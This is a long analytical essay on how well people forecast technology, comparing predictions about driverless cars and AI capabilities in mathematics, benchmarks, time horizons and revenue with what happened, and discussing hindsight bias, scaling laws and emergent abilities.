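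These writers had real evidence. As Chafkin noted, the few driverless cars on the road were mostly in a handful of sunny places and had trouble with bad weather and construction. Investors had also become much more pessimistic. Analysts had valued Waymo at $175 billion in 2018, while its latest funding round implied about $30 billion. But Waymo had been running a driverless service near Phoenix for two years and had just announced a pilot in Los Angeles. In 2022 it was reasonable to conclude that the technology was late and expensive and might never make money, but the evidence did not show that it would never work, let alone that this had always been clear.

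Marcus had a better claim to foresight when he wrote "I hate to say I told you so" in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* in August 2023. He quoted his 2016 interview at length, which lets readers check that he had warned about edge cases. But the quoted passage gave no date or probability, so it is hard to say what would have counted against it. He also acknowledged that snow and rain had become less of a problem since 2016, and he quoted an optimist who had just said that people had been promised self-driving cars and had got them "slightly late".

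By 2025 the tone had changed. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* said even the sceptics were running out of arguments, and in June 2026 Alvarez wrote that the case for computer drivers "keeps getting harder to argue with". Writers now had much better evidence than in 2022. A peer-reviewed study had covered 56 million driverless miles by the time the eWeek article appeared, and Waymo's data covered 220 million when Alvarez wrote.

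That evidence was limited to safety on mapped city streets. The cities in Waymo's data get hardly any snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down traffic jams and unusual incidents, Infobae reported. Other critics said the comparison partly measures the benefit of automatic braking, because it sets new cars full of sensors against the average human-driven car, which may be old. The head of the insurers' institute said the US didn't collect crash data well enough to monitor a large expansion.

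Most of the recent praise is about how safe the cars are now, not what people could have foreseen, so strictly speaking it isn't hindsight bias. It becomes hindsight bias when someone uses today's safety record, most of which didn't exist in 2022, to argue that the pessimists of that year ignored the obvious. Some optimists are also extrapolating again. eWeek calculated that Waymo would more than likely reach a million rides a week by early 2026 if it kept growing at the same rate, but by October it had reached just over half that.

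Neither success nor failure seems to have been obvious in 2022. Investors cut their valuation of Waymo by more than 80%, yet the company has grown since 2022.

### A foreseeable error or a reasonable bet

The best argument that the error was foreseeable is the order of events. By the end of June 2016, Google's project head had published a list of what his cars couldn't do, experts at a conference of 500 had mostly given dates of 2030 or later, RAND had shown why test driving couldn't prove safety, and Shladover had explained why the press was too optimistic. Ford, Zimmer and the transportation secretary made their forecasts after all of this. Many people at the time already expected a later date, so nobody needed hindsight to arrive at one. Anyone who knew how much mapping each city required also had a reason to doubt a forecast of national coverage within five years.

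But the sceptics were wrong about some important things. In 2016 Shladover, the best-informed of them, thought safe automated driving would need basic breakthroughs, including new ways of proving complex software correct, and doubted that machine learning was the obvious solution. Waymo instead makes a safety case, a structured argument backed by test results, and checks it against crashes on the road. Shladover expected level 4 cars within a decade, which was roughly right, but he thought they would be used most widely on freeways, with low-speed shuttles serving campuses and pedestrian zones. Driverless taxis spread on ordinary city streets instead, and freeways have been harder.

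The best defence of the optimists is that their bet was reasonable and succeeded late. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015 with 11 crashes and no deaths, and they were still improving. Nobody had automated driving before, so forecasters had no good way to tell whether the remaining problems would take three years or fifteen. The market was large enough that investing could make sense even with a 20% chance of success by 2021. Ten American cities now have driverless taxis, about three years after the deadline in Christiano's 2016 bet.

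This defence works for investments and for forecasts that came with a probability, and fairly well for predictions that small driverless services would open around 2020. It is much weaker for Zimmer's forecast that most Lyft rides would be autonomous by 2021, or for Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis in 2020, because those required solving the driving problem and then expanding across the country within a few years. Musk made his forecast in April 2019, before any American city had a driverless taxi service open to the general public.

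## Language models and mathematics: what was forecast and what happened

Forecasts about language models are better documented than forecasts about driverless cars. From 2021 onward, researchers asked large groups of people to forecast numbers for specific dates, so anyone can check what the forecasters expected without relying on memory or a journalist's paraphrase.

In mid-2021, forecasters had no obvious reason to think they were too cautious about AI. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

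### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

MATH is a set of problems from mathematics contests, collected by Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley. In August 2021 the best model solved 6.9% of them. At least one person had told the group that the benchmark was pointless, because it was so far beyond what models could do. That month the group opened a contest to predict the best score on MATH and three other benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate probabilities, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, reported how the first year went:

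| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

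The forecasters had also assigned probabilities to a range of scores, and the results on MATH and MMLU were at the far edge of that range. Hypermind's website limited how wide a range they could enter, which explains some of the miss on MMLU but probably not the one on MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought that even without the limit he would very likely have assigned less than a 5% chance to a MATH score of 50.3% or higher. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, with no such limit. They gave roughly a 25% chance that it would be above 50.3%, the score a model had reached in 2022.

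The size of the miss on MATH was partly due to luck. Google's result came out on 30 June 2022, the deadline for the forecasts. The previous record was about 7%, so one day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Steinhardt had himself been surprised in 2021 that the forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the contestants, but he had no recorded forecasts from them. He partly changed his mind a year later in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), explaining that he had based his low opinion of the experts on hallway conversations and that those who gave formal forecasts had done fairly well.

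Some forecasters learned quickly from the first miss. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June. By then the MATH score had reached 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his range, and the MMLU score was somewhat above the middle. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters, who had a month longer, missed badly on MMLU again. Their median at one point was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated at the time that combining two published methods would give 74.2%.

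### The tournament of 2022

In the same year, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made forecasts and then tried to change each other's minds. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned progress in AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that the two groups had given to what happened:

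| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad is a contest for the world's best high-school students. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together reached silver level, one point short of gold. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) notes that human experts translated the problems into a form the systems could read, and that the computing took days. According to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), gold was claimed for several systems a year later, and about half of them worked entirely in ordinary language. On this question the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible,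 and the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84.

Four misses in the same direction look worse than one, but how much worse depends on whether they had a common cause. If the four outcomes were independent and the superforecasters' probabilities were right, the chance of all four was

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about one in 32,000. But better language models improve all four results at once. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, the same as the least likely one by itself. The truth is somewhere in between, so the table is probably closer to one large surprise than to four.

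The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So the participants didn't underestimate technology in general. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

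Over the 38 questions, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

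### What AI researchers expected of mathematics

Surveys of AI researchers cover a longer period. AI Impacts ran its large survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the last round only in September 2026. For that round, it sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, got 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

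In that round, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium problems. By the end of 2024, mathematicians had solved one of them, without AI.

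The survey asks when a task will be "feasible", which Grace and colleagues defined in the 2023 round as meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. This wording should produce earlier dates than asking when a lab will actually produce a proof. In 2023 researchers answered 27 years, or about 2050. In 2024 they gave a date about four years later, although they moved their date for machines outperforming people at every task earlier, from 2047 to 2042.

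The date of 2054 is also less reliable than it appears. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, from which the researchers estimate a full curve. They then average the curves and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. If half the respondents were sure of a date before 2040 and the other half were sure of one after 2070, the average would reach 50% between those dates, when nobody expected it. The question format also affects the answers. In 2023, people who gave probabilities for fixed years put human-level AI 34 years away, compared with 17 years for people who gave years for fixed probabilities. Todd says the survey covers more than a thousand researchers, but each person sees only a few of the tasks. If the 2024 round assigned tasks as the 2023 round did, roughly 150 people answered this one. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace also advises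 readers to treat the answers as rough estimates.

None of this comes close to explaining a 28-year gap. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, Anthropic's model. The hypothesis is about the pattern of the prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The next day, the maintainers of the proof checker Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

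Whether "AI solved it" depends on the resolution criteria. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and he admits that he is not yet an expert in those parts, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). The proof would clearly count if the forecast question asked whether AI gave substantial help, but it might not if the question required AI to work entirely alone. A question about the prize money would stay open for years, because the Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute also hasn't decided how to treat a proof that relied so heavily on AI, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

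The researchers' forecast for a less demanding task, proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, was also far too late. In 2023 they expected AI to do this in 22 years. In May 2026 an AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. A mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended it "without any hesitation". A forecaster who had predicted in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top journal that year decided by the summer that she had been wrong. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. A result that is good enough for a journal can take years to appear in it.

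Specialists were surprised as well. On 6 October OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, called that "a colossal shock" and the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking", according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026). Others misremembered their earlier doubts. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complained in September about people who say that "no one ever denied" AI could do such things, when they had denied it themselves. He writes that twenty years ago even his most sceptical computer science colleagues would have named AI solving Millennium problems as a sign that it was time to panic.

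However, AI has not solved every problem mathematicians have given it. The research group Epoch AI maintains a list of open problems alongside FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics questions with known answers. By autumn 2026, AI had solved five of the 49 problems on the list alone and five more with people, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Of the 22 that mathematicians rated only "moderately interesting", 16 were still unsolved.

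### A survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict where AI would be at the end of 2025. The 421 people who answered were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were therefore much more bullish than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

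| Measure | Value at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
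| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but the nearly perfect one on FrontierMath benefited from news that came out during the survey. OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24%, and people who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that the median forecast from before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024, a year before the deadline. The model also raised the score on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%, but the forecasts for that benchmark were too high.

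The forecasters' largest proportional miss was on public concern about technology, which they forecast about three times too high. They also underestimated revenue by almost half. Their starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but correcting it to $6.4 billion would not have been enough. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would give at most $19.2 billion from that base, but it grew to 4.8 times its size.

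The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. Forecasters put the chance of an increase at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, which gave the forecasters an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as if they had answered 50% each time. The forecast for the fourth area, persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

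People's accuracy on these questions was little help in judging who was right on the larger ones. Those who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### The LEAP panel and METR's time horizon

Since summer 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of AI. It asked them whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which presents the project's first results, notes that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

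The experts were less pessimistic than the researchers of December 2024, but they still gave the Riemann proof little chance of coming as early as it did. They also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Todd, a panel member who generally expected faster progress than most, gave a 7% chance by December 2027. In August 2025, *The Mathematician's Assistant* called the resolution of major conjectures by AI "a distant prospect". According to Todd, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee the advances in mathematics, in a July 2025 forecast. Gary Marcus, whose warnings about self-driving cars held up well, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

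According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the experts gave a 50% chance that the best score on FrontierMath would reach 55% by 2027, and the same chance that it would reach 75% by 2030. By Todd's figures, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026, so it passed the level forecast for 2030 about four years early.

The results on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, are less clear. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% on its hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for 2030. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. Four earlier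 models had solved one problem each, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is a real improvement but only two more than those models had solved together. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, presumably on a different set of problems, since the benchmark changes over time.

LEAP has also asked about time horizons, a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs a model on the same tasks. Models fail more often on longer ones, and METR fits a curve to the success rate:

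success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which requires (*t*/*h*)ᵝ to be 0.25. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. Both horizons measure how long tasks take a person, and a model may finish a three-hour task in minutes.

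Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had passed the public's median forecast before the survey closed, and it was 18 minutes short of the experts' and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters', with nearly eight months of the year left. The same panelists expected eight-hour tasks by 2028 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts) or 2037 (the public), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

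### Forecasts that ran too fast

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The best-documented example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's own authors, compared its numbers for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, 13 months of progress in the scenario takes 20 months in reality. In July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75%.

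Individual predictions varied widely around this average. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at a yearly rate of about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. For time horizons, the result depends on which version of the forecast is used. The original graph contained an error, and progress ran at 66% of the pace it showed, but at 104% of the pace the forecasting model should have produced. The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Counting each one equally, instead of grouping them by category, gives 75% even on the February data.

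*AI 2027* was also meant to describe the most likely course of events, and its authors' median dates were later. If a forecaster thinks 2027 is the most likely single year for some advance but sees a long tail of possible delays, the median, the date by which the advance has a 50% chance of having happened, may be years later. *AI 2027*'s authors should therefore have expected somewhat slower progress than their scenario described.

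The heads of AI companies appear to have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted only one as correct, that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. Three of the four failures were Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth was an older forecast by a scientist, Geoffrey Hinton, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

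Five predictions are a small sample, and hardly a fair one, because the site deliberately collects the "loudest". Its grades are also open to dispute. *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would work more like employees in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this "fairly accurate", but the site gave Altman a fail for a similar claim.

Todd rates the company leaders' predictions much more favorably. He estimates that people would have done pretty well by expecting whatever the leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months. Most of the predictions could still have failed, because a forecast that comes true a year late is wrong at its deadline. For example, the State of AI Report, a yearly review that grades its own predictions, predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It marked this wrong a year later, though the prediction eventually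 came true. A year's delay may matter little to someone deciding whether to prepare, but the delays with driverless cars were much longer.

### The dispute over the record

In October 2026, Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, experts did somewhat better, and those who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders. Todd counts himself among those who underestimated AI, since he had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and AI passed that a year early. One reason he gives is that progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how much progress a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark represents.

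Some forecasts were accurate, and not all the errors were underestimates. In 2025 the AI Digest forecasters were close on three of five benchmarks and overestimated public concern about technology. Steinhardt and Metaculus did well in 2023. Most of the misses since then share a cause, as in the 2022 tournament, because the same improvement in models' reasoning raised the scores on FrontierMath, on programming tests and on unsolved problems. Still, when forecasts of AI capabilities were badly wrong, they were nearly always too low, and in mathematics the errors were very large.

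Another objection is that the forecasters were predicting the wrong thing. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released on the tasks their staff give to AI. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes in Google's data and 16 minutes in OpenAI's. The OpenAI figure is Naam's own and already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI one. He also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

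Part of the gap comes from how people measure time. METR measures a task by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and it has estimated that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR counts as two and a half hours might therefore take an OpenAI researcher 15 minutes. This could account for a factor of ten. The remaining factor of three or four probably reflects the messiness of real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that benchmark tasks lack features such as incomplete information, limited resources and the need to coordinate with others.

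Even if Naam is right, the LEAP panelists' forecasts were too low, because they were predicting METR's measurement itself. His argument is a much stronger objection to *AI 2027*, whose story depends on AI doing real research. By his calculation, the original scenario overstated the length of real-world tasks AI could do by more than a factor of 100. The scenario allowed for a gap between benchmark times and real ones, as Naam acknowledges, but evidently not one this large.

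Other sceptics look at the economy. Hanania accepts that the people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, and finds the lack of disruption more puzzling as a result. "Where is the growth? The job loss?" he asks. Todd agrees that large effects on economic output and employment haven't appeared, but he and most other forecasters hadn't expected them by now. The lack of such effects counts against people who forecast an early transformation of the economy, and in favour of the same forecasters who underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics.

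Forecasts for the next few years are also modest. A 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how AI would affect economic growth. According to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, respondents expected moderate progress in AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. Even with rapid progress, only the AI specialists expected growth of more than 4% a year. Klement concludes that the economic effect will be moderate at best. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes what seems to be the same survey but stresses the fastest scenarios, in which growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War. The two accounts are compatible because Klement focuses on moderate AI progress and Chivers on fast progress. Forecasters have tended to give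 too little weight to fast progress, so the modest figures may be too low even if the respondents are right about the economics.

Revenue is the best evidence that forecasters also underestimated AI's progress outside tests. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Use at work also grew faster than expected, though by a smaller margin. Most LEAP forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Customers don't spend this much for benchmark scores, but their spending doesn't measure how much more they produce. Todd may have overcorrected in forecasting revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies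 at the end of 2026, which is the one number he thinks could turn out too high.

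## Judging whether an AI capability was predictable

A capability was predictable if some method available at the time gave it a high probability without giving equally high probabilities to many things that never happened. Without the second condition, someone who predicted every possible breakthrough would get credit for the real ones. Once a machine can do something, people soon find an explanation that makes the ability look like the obvious next step, but an explanation found afterward doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the ability.

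Predictability also depends on what one tries to forecast. In 2020, researchers could forecast quite accurately how well larger language models would guess the next word of a text, but not what the models would be able to do as a result.

### Scaling laws

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over a large amount of text to get the model's average error, also called the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of about 2.3, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of 0.

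Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss fell along a smooth curve:

*L* = (*K* / *N*)ᵅ

Here *N* is the number of parameters, and *K* (about 88 trillion) and α (about 0.076) are constants fitted to the results. Curves of the same form link the loss to the amount of training text (α = 0.095) and to computing power (α = 0.050). Each curve applies only when the other two factors aren't in short supply.

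This is a power law, so multiplying the model's size by a given number always multiplies the loss by the same factor. Doubling the size multiplies it by 2⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶, or about 0.95. That is a small gain, but Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it shrinking at the top of their range, although they noted that the curve must flatten eventually. They advised spending extra computing power mostly on larger models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to models such as GPT-3. (Researchers at DeepMind revised the advice in 2022, finding that the training text should grow about as fast as the model.)

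GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as Kaplan's largest model. According to the formula, that increase lowers the loss from 2.30 to 1.60, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 10% to 20%. Nobody could tell from these figures whether the model would pass an exam.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) shows how large the gap between loss and ability can be. The right-hand column below gives the paper's figures for GPT-3 models of different sizes. The losses come from Kaplan's formula and are only approximate, because GPT-3 was trained on different text.

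| Parameters | Loss from the formula | Three-digit additions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion | Above 2.07 | Under 1% |
| 13 billion | 1.95 | 8% |
| 175 billion | 1.60 | 80% |

DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar jump on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams on which guessing scores 25%. Models with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the one with 280 billion scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to daily weather, which varies much more than the seasonal average.

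"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" points out that nobody may know about an ability until someone tries the right input. People can't forecast a capability that nobody has thought to ask about. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found that they could get it to discuss any topic.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

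Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would therefore not predict it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

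Addition is a good example. The sum of two three-digit numbers often has four digits, and the usual score counts it as wrong unless all four are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *q*, and the digits are independent, it gets the whole sum right with probability *q*⁴. At 30% per digit, that is under 1% of sums. At 53% it is about 8%, and at 95% about 81%. I chose these per-digit figures to match GPT-3's scores, so they

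 only illustrate the mechanism. But someone who had tracked single digits would have seen the ability coming well before someone who tracked whole sums.

This advice is useful for the next forecast but weaker as evidence that the jump was predictable, because researchers who know a jump happened can try several ways of scoring and keep the one that gives a smooth curve. Predicting scores from smaller models has also remained difficult. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found predictable trends in only 39% of cases.

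### Choosing the curve afterwards

If twenty trends in AI each have an even chance of continuing for the next five years, about ten will. If a writer then looks back and shows only those ten, readers may conclude that trends in AI rarely stop.

Long-running trends can mislead in the same way. If a trend has a 50% chance of continuing each year, it has about a 3% chance of lasting five years. But among twenty independent trends like this, there is a 47% chance that at least one lasts that long.

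A good fit to past data doesn't solve the problem. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population, as Newsbomb's *Μια ανατριχιαστική μαθηματική εξίσωση προέβλεψε την «ακριβή ημερομηνία»* recounts. Because growth had kept speeding up, the curve rose without limit as it approached Friday, 13 November 2026. They called this date "doomsday" for effect and expected something to change before then. Growth slowed, and a little over eight billion people were alive when the date passed.

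"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) gave a formula and its constants before anyone had trained the larger models on which the formula was later tested. Its curve is therefore much better evidence of predictability than a graph drawn in 2026.

### Crediting the forecaster who was right

With enough forecasters, somebody will be right about almost anything. Suppose 1% of them have real insight into AI and get half of their bold predictions right, while the other 99% get 5% right by luck. Of those who get one bold prediction right, only about 9% have insight. Of those who get two out of two, about half do, and of those who get three out of three, 91% do. This assumes the predictions are unrelated. Three correct predictions that all depend on better language models are weaker evidence of insight.

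By itself, Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast about mathematics is therefore only modest evidence of foresight. We would also want to know how his other forecasts turned out.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, has a longer record. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the near future. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, credits him with correctly predicting that chatbots would write notes to themselves while reasoning and then develop into agents, and that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Kokotajlo also expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI that would shift people's political views, and an internet split along ideological lines, but these mostly didn't happen. Similarly, the technical forecasts in *AI 2027* are roughly on track, but the scenario had China centralizing its AI laboratories by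 mid-2026, which didn't happen.

Kokotajlo's technical predictions were too specific and too early to dismiss as luck. His misses suggest that his skill was in forecasting the technology, and that his political forecasts deserve less trust.

### Redefining the achievement

AI researchers have long complained that once a machine can do something, people stop calling it AI. The Riemann proof has already prompted a similar reaction. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the mathematician Eugenia Cheng compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a great achievement in helicopter technology but not in mountaineering. She objects to calling the proof mathematics but doesn't say it was easy, and her objection has no bearing on a forecast that AI would produce a proof.

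People may also have good reason to find a task less impressive after a machine does it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, defends this reaction in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017). Because people are unsure how hard each task is for a machine, the first impressive tasks machines manage will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Yudkowsky argues that when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mainly that a machine could win at chess without general techniques. He thinks AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was stronger evidence of progress because its methods were more general.

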